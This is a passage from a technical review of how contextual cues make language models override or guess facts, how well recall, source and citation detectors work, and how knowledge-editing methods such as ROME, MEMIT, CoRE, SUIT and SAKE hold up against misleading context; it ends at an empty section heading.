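A direct test would ask about facts the model has stored and facts it hasn't, pairing each with an affiliation that fits the fact and one that doesn't. The most useful cases are people whose work is unusual for one of their groups. For example, a researcher might belong to a physics department and a bird society, and be best known for a paper on birdsong. Mentioning the bird society would suggest the right paper, while mentioning the physics department would suggest something about physics. Both affiliations should be true, because a false one might lead the model to assume that the question is about someone else with the same name.

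To identify facts the model has stored, researchers would keep only those that it gives correctly across several wordings of the question and rarely gives for invented people with similar profiles. For facts it can't have stored, they could use papers published after its training data ends, as Kreutner and colleagues did with votes. They would then ask each question with no affiliation, with a matching affiliation and with a conflicting one. The table shows how to interpret the answers.

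| | No affiliation | Matching affiliation | Conflicting affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored fact** | Right, because researchers selected it that way | Right again: expected, and no evidence of recall by itself | Right: the fact withstands the cue. A physics paper: an override |
| **No stored fact** | Declines: the model recognises the gap. A title: a guess | Right or nearly right: a guess that looks like knowledge | A physics paper: an educated guess from the affiliation |

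A physics paper in the last column can mean two different things, which is why the test needs both rows. It also needs a neutral sentence of similar length, because some answers would change after any addition. The rate of overrides is then:

override rate = share of stored facts replaced by a physics-type answer after the conflicting affiliation − share replaced by such an answer after the neutral sentence

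Suppose the test contains 200 stored facts (all figures here are invented). The conflicting affiliation replaces 30 of them with answers typical of the group, and the neutral sentence replaces 4. The override rate is 15% − 2% = 13%. If the same affiliation produces typical answers for 60% of the facts that the model hasn't stored, then storing a fact protects it considerably, and most errors of this kind in ordinary use are probably guesses. If the two rates were 55% and 60%, storing the fact would make almost no difference. An override rate near zero would mean that affiliations cause errors mainly about people on whom the model has stored little information. Developers could then do more good by training models to decline to answer than by protecting the recall of stored facts.

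Refusals need to be counted separately, because mentioning a person's affiliation may make a model less likely to decline as well as suggest what to say. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, but it might have answered if the question had mentioned his employer. If an affiliation led a model to answer more often about facts it can't have stored, that would show the first effect. Anthropic's account of familiar names makes this plausible, but the interventions changed internal features, not the description of the person.

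For opinions, the test should include a version that quotes the person. The prompt would place a politician's statement against a law next to the name of a party that supports the law, then ask for the politician's position. If the model answers that the politician supports the law, it has misread the quote, regardless of what it has stored. Repeating the question with a fictional name would help locate the cause. If the error remains, it probably comes from the party label. Otherwise, it probably comes from what the model associates with the politician.

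## Whether a model or a monitor can tell that an answer came from association

Suppose a prompt mentions the BBC, and this leads a model to say that the journalist from Glasgow was born in London. A warning would help the user, and in some cases the model should decline to answer. Both require detecting how the answer arose. The model might do this itself, or a monitor (a separate program that reads the model's output or internal values) might do it.

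A detector could show which source the model used (such as the prompt or its training), whether the answer is false, or whether "London" overrode a stored fact. None of these findings follows from the others, because a model can copy a true answer from the prompt or recall a false one from training, and a false answer need not be an override.

### Surnames that predict a birthplace

Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, on the theory that a model is less sure of an answer it has made up. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this theory by planting a correlation in the training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They also linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Each person had the attribute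 linked to their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise had one chosen at random from all the possible values. The surname therefore gives no information at ρ = 0 and fully determines the attribute at ρ = 1.

The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people. They also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model, on a mix of web text and the invented biographies.

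The test of the detectors on the small models used questions about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 others who differed from them only in their middle names. The models had never seen the second group, so any answer about those people was a guess. Three of the detectors used the model's output probabilities, one used a score from its attention heads, and the last was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

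Studies of detectors usually report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen guess gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen recalled answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that works no better than chance scores 0.5.

Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2. Another version of the experiment linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own output, had an AUROC of nearly 1 without this link, but its AUROC fell steeply as the link became stronger.

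Wang and colleagues also tried to train the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people by including such examples in the training data. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Models with about 1 billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals, not wrong answers. These results suggest that a strong correlation makes it hard for a model to tell known people from unknown ones.

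### Why a guess can look like recall

The reason is easiest to see in a model that has learned the surname rule perfectly. When such a model meets an unknown person, its confidence in the city linked to the surname is:

confidence = ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of possible cities

With 100 possible cities (an invented number), the confidence is 1% at ρ = 0, 50.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 90.1% at ρ = 0.9. If the model is almost certain about the people it has memorised, the gap in confidence between recall and guessing shrinks from about 99 percentage points at ρ = 0 to about 10 at ρ = 0.9. Repeated sampling doesn't help much either, because at ρ = 0.9 about nine out of ten sampled answers would name the same city.

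This confidence is reasonable, because in the invented world nine out of ten people with that surname do come from that city. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can distinguish recall from guessing, not whether it can distinguish true answers from false ones. The people with changed middle names have no true birthplace. If they did, a perfect detector of guesses would flag all ten answers, including the nine correct ones, but nothing in the model could show which one was wrong.

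Wang and colleagues support the experiment with a theoretical argument. They represent each question as a point on a sphere, with +1 or −1 as its answer. Correlation regions cover a share of roughly ρ of the sphere, and in each one 99% of the answers are the same. Elsewhere, the two answers are equally common, so a learner can only memorise the answer to each question individually. For a new point in a region where 99% of the answers are +1, the best prediction is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. Where the two answers are equally common, it is 0. The absolute value of the prediction is the learner's confidence, and the detector flags any answer with confidence below a fixed threshold.

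This detector works only if the learner is confident about its training examples but not about new ones. The researchers examined kernel regression, which predicts an answer from the answers to similar training examples. If the method smooths its predictions, it learns the correlation but fails to memorise the exceptions. If it treats only nearly identical examples as similar, it memorises everything and has no confidence about new examples. Detecting guesses is then trivial, but the method has learned nothing it can apply to new cases.

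The main theorem covers learners that do both, fitting every training example and still predicting new ones well. With N training examples, for all but a small share δ of points, the proof gives:

average confidence about a new point in a correlation region ≥ 0.98 − C ÷ (δ × N^α)

C and α are positive constants, so the last term shrinks as N grows. With enough data, a threshold below 0.98 will therefore miss almost all guesses in the correlation regions.

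The theorem extends to neural networks only if they are wide enough for kernel regression to describe them well, and only under further technical conditions. It covers only detectors that use the confidence of the output, so it doesn't rule out signs of guessing in a model's internal values, although the probes in the experiment found no reliable one.

### The same problem in existing models

Nobody controls ρ in real training text, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

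overlap = articles that mention both entities ÷ articles that mention at least one of them

Researchers asked four models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured the overlap between the entities in each question and those in the model's most common answer. When the overlap was greater, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts. This alone doesn't show a fault, since a strong association often leads to the right answer. The results for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, are better evidence because the researchers also tested whether detectors could tell right answers from wrong ones. On the 20% of questions with the greatest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance.

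One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The error resembles Claude's choice of a famous deep-learning paper for Karpathy, except that here the question mentions the field. Wang and colleagues think the model had very probably seen the right answer during training, but they didn't test whether it had stored that answer. A simple first test would be to ask again without the words "computer scientist".

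An association with the person can cause the same difficulty as an association with a group. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name. They put 12,293 questions to Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers by how much they depended on the entity, they blocked attention to the entity's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers. Llama-3 made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

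They then tested how well five signals distinguished each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internal vector at the entity's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the entity's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the entity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

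Attention did poorly partly because the researchers chose the associated errors for their strong dependence on the entity's name. That choice affects the other signals less directly, but they also did much worse on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about an entity, not whether the answer is true.

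Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. Llama-3 declined only 33% of new questions of the associated-error kind after training on such errors, compared with 82% when it was trained and tested on other errors. Associated errors were also most common for popular entities, making up 14% of answers about the most popular third of the range and 1% about the least popular third. A system that warns users only about obscure entities would therefore miss many of these errors.

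A detector can also appear to recognise truth when it is responding to something else. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a well-known probe whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. The probe seems to have learned to recognise true sentences that contain no negation.

### Detecting which source the model used

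A model's internal values reflect how it produced its answer, so they may be better suited to identifying the answer's source than to judging its truth. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. Earlier probes were trained on prompts that contradicted what the model remembered, which mixes up which source the model used with how it handles a conflict. Brink and colleagues instead built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each answer should be available from only one source.

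They picked out named entities from Wikipedia passages. For each one, they tested in three ways whether the model could produce the name without the passage. If it succeeded even once, they removed the name from the passage and asked the model to supply it, which it could do only from memory. If it failed every time, they left the name in the passage, so the model had to read it there. Both kinds of prompt ended with a sentence to complete, such as "The city is called".

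The researchers recorded the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as they answered. The best probe had a macro F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the answer and 0.92 to 0.93 at the first token, before the model had written the full name. Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68.

A simpler linear probe was also 94 to nearly 100% accurate on two other datasets without further training. However, one dataset contained only questions to answer from a passage and the other only questions to answer from memory, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also have done well. Brink and colleagues checked for this by adding unrelated passages to questions that the models could answer from memory. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When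 they put the right answer inside an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex probe's to 0.54, close to chance.

Models made more errors when they used the wrong source. When a model needed its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, its error rate was up to about 70% higher. When it needed the passage but relied on memory, the rate was about 30% higher. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to up to 34% in the first case and 26% in the second. The increases don't prove that the choice of source caused the errors, because a model with a weak memory of a fact may be more likely both to use the passage and to be wrong. Models also gave many wrong answers when they used the right source.

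Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, started from attention heads. They compared how much each head contributed to answers when the model had to use a false passage and when it had no passage:

head's score = average contribution with the passage − average contribution without it

They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads, after the parameters, or weights, that store what a model has learned. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the relevant type lowered accuracy by 14 to 64 percentage points, depending on the test. Removing in-context heads also harmed answers to questions without a passage, because some of these heads mainly process the question. Others, which they call retrieval heads, copy the answer from the passage.

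The researchers then built a probe that measures how strongly the retrieval heads promote the first token of the answer. Its AUROC for separating copied from remembered answers was 0.95 for Llama, 0.98 for Mistral and 0.94 for Gemma 2. The heads' attention also located the copied word exactly in 97%, 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, so a user could see which words in a document the answer came from. In one of their examples, a passage describes a firefighter named Mike Tyson, and the probe is meant to show whether the answer "firefighter" or "boxer" came from that passage.

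However, this method detects copying. When a sentence about Honda leads a model to answer "Japanese", the model gets only the company from the sentence and draws the link to Japan from its training, so neither "prompt" nor "memory" fully describes the source. Brink and colleagues didn't test such answers either. Their probe would have to choose one label, and either could mislead the user.

Methods for detecting an answer's source may not work on new material. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports a measure of how much a model relies on memory instead of the supplied text. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.97 on one collection of books but only 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance, on another dataset.

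### Asking the model where its answer came from

A simpler option is to ask the model. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) gave four models with 7 to 32 billion weights a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The models usually reported the document when it said that the capital of France is Paris, and their own knowledge when it was about the capital of Canada.

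To find out what these reports depend on, the researchers edited the key-value cache, where a model keeps the vectors from the prompt that later tokens need. After the model had answered, but before they asked about the source, they replaced or deleted the part of the cache that held the document. The report never changed, so the model wasn't rereading the document to find out where its answer came from.

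They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report changed to match the copied vectors every time, in all four models, so processing the question and answer leaves a trace that the model later uses to report its source.

These reports are therefore more than a guess based on the text. But the trace may record only that the document supported the answer, not that the model used it. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" would probably have answered "Paris" anyway, and Afendulev and colleagues say their main comparison can't separate the two possibilities. They also kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, so the 100% figure doesn't mean the reports are always accurate. The irrelevant documents in these runs didn't change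 the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would report after an unrelated sentence misled it.

### False citations

A model's citations are meant to show where each claim came from, but a citation can be wrong even when the claim is correct. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that correctly states a drug dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives the dose as 10 mg.

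They had two versions of Llama-3 write long reports from up to 15 documents, and used a larger Llama model to judge whether each cited document supported the sentence. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample of 100. The 8-billion-weight model produced 465 correct citations and 107 false ones. For each citation, the researchers calculated four scores from the model's internal values at the citation number:

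- how closely the citation's vector matches the parts of the documents that the model attended to;
- how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which may help the model to combine information;
- how large a change the MLP layers make to the residual stream;
- how far the changes from attention and the MLP layers point in the same direction.

A classifier that combined the scores reached an AUROC of 0.737 for the 8-billion-weight model, compared with 0.536 for an earlier method that also used internal signals. The gain over perplexity alone, a much simpler measure, was modest, since perplexity scored 0.670. The classifier's precision was 0.334, so only a third of the citations it flagged were false. In a hundred citations, about 19 would be false, and the classifier would flag about 39, including 13 of the false ones. It could help an editor decide what to check first, but it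 is too inaccurate for removing citations automatically.

The MLP layers made larger changes for correct citations than for false ones. Since these layers probably store many facts, Dassen and colleagues suggest that a model cites more reliably when its memory supports what it reads. If so, the use of memory is not always a warning sign. Attention to the first token was also higher for correct citations in both models. The other two scores were less consistent. In the smaller model, attention and the MLP layers agreed more closely for correct citations, but in the best detector for the larger model they agreed less.

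### Detecting an override

None of these methods tests directly for an override. The most direct check is to ask the question again without the suspected cue and compare the answers. But if a monitor had flagged every answer that Llama-3 changed in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with unrelated sentences, only 30% of the flagged answers would have gone from right to wrong, and 19% would have gone from wrong to right. The monitor would also need evidence that the model had stored the answer it gave without the cue, rather than guessed it.

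Rewording a question can also bring out a fact that the original wording did not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when a researcher rephrases the question from errors that recur in every wording. It treats knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one of the conditions tested. This standard is generous because more attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly.

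If the misleading association is part of the question, a monitor can't remove the whole cue without changing what the user asked. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes single phrases instead. In one example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician was on Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The label fits both men, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, and the paper suggests that the model associates the label more strongly with him.

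Their method first blanks out each key phrase in turn and measures how the chosen answer's lead over the alternative changes. It then deletes an influential phrase and repeats the measurements on the rest. If the original answer was wrong, deleting the misleading phrase can let the right answer take the lead, but if it was right, deleting the phrase that supported it tends to leave the model unsure. A classifier learns to recognise these patterns. CoDA also masks parts of a question, but it looks for a word that the model has neglected rather than a phrase that has too much influence.

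Tong and colleagues tested the classifier on questions about scientists from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether such errors come from missing knowledge or from a stronger association. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.794 on all the questions and 0.910 on those where a separate test had shown that the model had the relevant knowledge. On the second set, three uncertainty-based methods scored only 0.518 to 0.593. Without further training, the classifier reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

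Of these methods, this one comes closest to detecting an override, because it works best when the model has the knowledge and still gets the answer wrong. But the researchers trained the classifier to separate wrong answers from right ones, and they attributed only 57% of the errors in the second set to a competing association. The method also needs two candidate answers and many runs of the model for each question, although faster versions did almost as well.

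The table shows what each method measures and what a system could tell the user on the strength of it.

| Method | What it measures | What the system could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and internal probes, as tested by Wang and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues | Intended to measure truth, but mostly shows whether the answer resembles recall | An alarm suggests a guess, but no alarm doesn't mean the answer is true |
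| Source probe from Brink and colleagues | Source: prompt or memory | Whether the answer seems to come from the supplied text |
| Retrieval heads, from Kahardipraja and colleagues | Source: copied or remembered | Which words in the text the model copied |
| The model's own report, studied by Afendulev and colleagues | Source, as the model reports it | What the model reports, with a note that its accuracy is uncertain |
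| Citation scores from Dassen and colleagues | Whether the cited document supports the claim | Which citations to check first |
| Removing phrases, from Tong and colleagues | Truth, most accurately when the model has the knowledge | Which phrase the answer depends on |
| Asking again without the cue | Whether the cue changed the answer; an override only if the first answer was a stored fact | Both answers, and what changed between them |

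## What contextual cues do to edited facts, and what edits do to the use of context

Knowledge editing lets developers correct one fact without retraining the whole model. It changes the model's weights or activations so that the model gives a new answer about that fact while its other answers stay the same. If the edit works, the new answer becomes the stored fact, and a contextual cue can override it like any other. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, describe a model edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon. When a question about who develops the iPhone came before the prompt about Cook, the model answered "Apple" again.

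### How an edit writes a new answer

ROME, the editing method from Meng and colleagues, changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer, which it treats as a memory of keys and values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the entity's name, and the value is the vector that comes out. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME keeps the key and gives it a new value.

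The words before a name slightly alter its key, so ROME runs the name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the results. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" after those texts. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", which helps the Space Needle to remain a tower. With W as the matrix, k as the key and v as the new value, the edit is:

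new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect along directions that many keys share. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For another entity with key j, the output changes by:

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀj ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The other entity therefore receives a fraction of the same change, and the fraction depends on how much the two keys overlap.

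An invented example leaves out C and uses keys of two numbers. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (2, 1), and W is a single row, (0, 1), whose output pushes the model towards "Paris". The output for the Space Needle is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. To raise it to 6, ROME changes the row to (2, 2). This also raises the output for a tower with the key (1, 0) from 0 to 2, although nobody meant to edit that tower. A tower with the key (−1, 2) keeps its output of 2.

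MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It looks for the weights that minimise:

‖new W × K − V‖² + λ × ‖new W × K₀ − W × K₀‖²

K and V contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ contains keys for facts that should stay the same. The first term measures how far the new facts are from their targets, the second measures how much the update disturbs the old ones, and λ balances the two. AlphaEdit, a later method based on MEMIT, restricts the update to directions that have almost no effect on the keys in K₀.

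### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used average causal-tracing results to choose ROME's layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also identifies the best layer for an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

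rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

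ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so much of that variation probably comes from the last layer. Edits can still succeed at almost any layer, including those where tracing shows little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried a method that closely resembles tracing, adding noise to the entity's name and editing the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing results did predict how well these edits worked, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

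The residual stream may explain this, although that is an inference. An MLP layer can add a push towards "Paris" at the name's last token regardless of where the push towards "Seattle" comes from, as long as later attention heads still read the result. The new answer can then outscore the old one without replacing it. A successful edit is also poor evidence about where a model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case in which edits seemed to be convincing evidence for a behaviour's location, but the location was wrong. In later work, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*) propose that certain fixed layers suit edits to many different facts, so there would be no need to search for a layer for each fact.

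### Why the old answer can return

ROME and MEMIT change what an entity's name contributes to the answer, but they don't deliberately change what other words contribute. In the additive account of recall, "iPhone" still raises the score of "Apple", and the model answers "Apple" again if that increase is larger than the lead "Amazon" has over it. The random texts used during editing do little to prevent this. In MEMIT, they begin with ordinary words such as "The" and "Because" and have little to do with the fact being edited.

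The old fact may also survive in the weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that original facts remain encoded after an edit and that excessive attention keeps them from reaching the output. A single sparse mask over the weights, trained on a small set of edits, recovered the original answers for edited facts outside that set as well.

### Testing edits with misleading sentences

To test how well edits withstand context, Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED from the edits in CounterFact. For each edit, they searched Wikidata for entities with a direct link to the edited entity, the old answer or the new answer. They took the ten linked words that were rarest in their collection and kept the five closest in meaning to the entity or answer they were linked to. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each one.

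One edit in CHED changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Some of its test sentences mention Magic Johnson, linked to Jordan; FIBA, linked to basketball; and football, linked to soccer. Others mention Jordan, basketball or soccer directly. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the linked words and picked the one that brought back old answers the most, so CHED is harder than a random sample of ordinary text.

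An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. The table shows the success rates after 1,000 edits to the chat version of Llama-3 8B. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own editing method.

| Sentence before the question | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Mentions the entity | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
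| Mentions the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Mentions the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Mentions a word linked to the entity | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Mentions a word linked to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Mentions a word linked to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

Mentioning the old answer lowered the success of edits the most. Park and colleagues report average relative declines of 38.2% for Llama 3 and 40.4% for Mistral across seven methods, including two versions of CoRE. On Llama 3, MEMIT's success rate fell by 44.5 percentage points, or 49% of its original value. A word linked to the old answer lowered MEMIT's success rate by 18.2 points even though the prompt didn't contain the old answer, so copying alone can't explain the loss.

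The unedited model gave the "new" answer 40.1% of the time when the preceding sentence mentioned it, so high scores in that row are weak evidence of the edit's effect.

The linked word alone was about as disruptive as the full sentence (73.2% success against 72.7%). In a separate test that checked only the first ten tokens of the reply, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after a sentence with a word linked to the old answer. When the researchers presented the same sentence as a message from the user, success fell to 73.9%. Replacing the linked word with a random one raised it to 85.2%.

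MEMIT scored 86.5% over ten tokens and 72.7% over 50, so some of the failures in the longer test may be replies that began with the new answer and mentioned the old one later.

### CoRE and its costs

CoRE changes MEMIT in two ways. It replaces the random texts used during editing with texts built from the entity, the old answer and the new answer, so the search for a new value has to work after misleading words. It also adds a term to the quantity that this search minimises:

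added term = λ ÷ (number of layers × vector length) × sum of squared distances between the vectors from each pair of contexts

The term is zero if the model's internal vectors are the same whatever text came before, and it grows as they diverge. Park and colleagues added it because they found that editing with MEMIT makes these vectors vary more across contexts.

On Llama 3, CoRE raised the success rate of edits from 72.7% to 83.1% when a word linked to the old answer came first. Most of that gain came from the new editing texts, which reached 80.1% without the added term. When the old answer itself came first, success rose from 46.4% to 55.4%, so CoRE still failed in almost half of those cases. After editing with CoRE, the model attended less to words linked to the old answer and more to words linked to the new one.

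CoRE did not repair the damage that editing does to other facts. The score for facts that should have stayed the same was 48.1% before editing, 34.7% after MEMIT and 34.8% after CoRE. General ability, averaged over five tests, fell from 49.9% to 47.6% on Llama 3 and from 51.4% to 45.3% on Mistral. A model can keep repeating an edited answer because it has lost the ability to do much else. On Llama 3, EMMET withstood the old answer best, keeping a success rate of 78.0%, but general ability fell to 7.4%.

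### Narrower edits and edits at the output

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), a later method, restricts both the key and the value. It finds the directions shared by the keys of 10,000 entities and removes them from the edited entity's key, which reduces its overlap with other entities' keys.

For the value, SUIT finds one direction associated with the new answer and another associated with the old, then swaps the vector's strengths along them. Suppose the directions are at right angles, and the vector measures 1 along the new answer's direction and 5 along the old answer's. The edit adds 4 to the first and subtracts 4 from the second, leaving 5 and 1. SUIT is therefore designed to weaken the old answer as well as strengthen the new one.

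Park, Kim and Jo ran their CounterFact tests only on facts that the model had answered correctly before the edit, which makes the results better evidence about replacing stored facts. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, SUIT preserved the answers to 74.2% of similar facts, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit and 28.2% for MEMIT. The model edited with SUIT gave the new answer to 99.7% of the edited questions. But after 5,000 edits, SUIT preserved only 19.5% of the similar facts.

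SUIT also did better on CHED, but by a smaller margin. After a sentence that mentioned the old answer, it succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 88.6% for AlphaEdit and 73.6% for MEMIT. The CoRE paper reports only 46.4% for MEMIT on this kind of prompt, so the two papers evidently tested MEMIT differently, and their results don't show whether SUIT is better than CoRE.

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, leave the weights alone and change the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model turns it into logits. For each edit they generate about 100 paraphrases of the fact, and can add sentences that follow from it. They record the final vectors when the model gives the old answer, and again when an added instruction makes it give the new one. SAKE then learns a transformation:

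new vector = A × old vector + b

A and b are chosen to give the transformed vectors the same average and pattern of variation as the vectors for the new answer. By that point in the model, contributions from the name and its context have been added together, so the transformation can in principle counteract both.

The researchers tested SAKE with two prompts that question an edit. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the wording of both prompts. The first rejects the new answer as contradicting what the speaker knows and asks the model to think again. The second states the old fact, includes an apology for the confusion, and repeats the question. After the first prompt, Llama 2 kept the new answer 92.0% of the time with SAKE and 1.3% with ROME. After the second, it kept the new answer 98.7% of the time with SAKE and 23.3% with ROME.

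A model can resist doubt about a new fact without having learned it. A simpler method, which adds the same vector to every relevant prompt, scored 98.0% on the second test but produced the new answer for only 33.7% of ordinary paraphrases, compared with 82.0% for SAKE. SAKE was much less reliable on questions that combine the new fact with another, such as who the US president's son is after an edit changes the president. On one type of combined question, Llama 2 answered 44.3% correctly.

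SAKE intervenes only when a prompt is close enough to the paraphrases. A wider limit catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions. On Llama 2, SAKE preserved 85.6% of unrelated answers, compared with 93.5% for ROME. These tests covered one edit at a time.

### Edited facts that depend on their original text

Edits so far have been single facts, but developers may prefer to train on a whole article. The model can then have the opposite problem and recall the new fact only when the right context is present. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to predict each next word of short texts, then asked about facts from different parts of them. The later a fact appeared, the less accurately the models recalled it. Scores for overlap with the correct wording were up to 56.0% lower for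 the last facts than for the first.

The paper's example is a text that gives Lionel Messi's date of birth before saying that he won the 2022 World Cup. The birth date always comes before the World Cup win during training, so the model may learn to depend on the date as well as Messi's name when predicting the win. A user who asks what Messi won in 2022 leaves the birth date out.

To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues put the earlier part of the text back in front of each question, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer, which had fallen sharply for later facts, almost fully recovered. The models had therefore learned the facts but couldn't retrieve them from the question alone, so the facts did not yet count as stored.

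Zhou and colleagues also prove that a single training step can cause this in a simplified transformer. The proof assumes that one relevant word and one incidental word receive almost all the attention. Training links the new answer to the two words together, so when the incidental word is missing, the model instead gives an answer it already associated with the relevant word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds 2 points to the new answer through each of two words, and that the relevant word already gives an old answer 3 points. With both words present, the new answer wins 4 to 3. With the relevant word alone, it scores only 2, so the old answer wins. The theorem doesn't prove that this happens after many training steps in a large model, but the test with restored text suggests that something similar does.

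Simple remedies did not work well. Splitting the texts into separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but hurt recall of earlier ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "he" no longer shows who it is about. Training on paraphrases worsened recall of facts in every position.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, COIN, compares the model's predictions after the full preceding text with its predictions after only the last few tokens. It penalises any difference, using the same formula as Du and colleagues' persuasion score, averaged over the positions in the text. COIN adds this penalty to the ordinary training objective, along with another for disturbing the model's responses to general text. With COIN, the decline from the first facts to the last shrank from 41.8% to 22.9%. The researchers report this as a 45.2% reduction, which is the relative difference between the two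 figures, not a 45.2% improvement in recall. They suggest that some decline remains partly because COIN always uses the same number of recent tokens, while some facts need more context to make sense.

Context doesn't always have this effect. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that presenting new facts through stories helped in every setting tested. The method trains the model to reason with the new facts and uses a "context dropout rate" of 0.9, which presumably means the model usually has to work without the story. If so, training discourages the dependence that Zhou and colleagues found.

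### When an edit spreads to other entities

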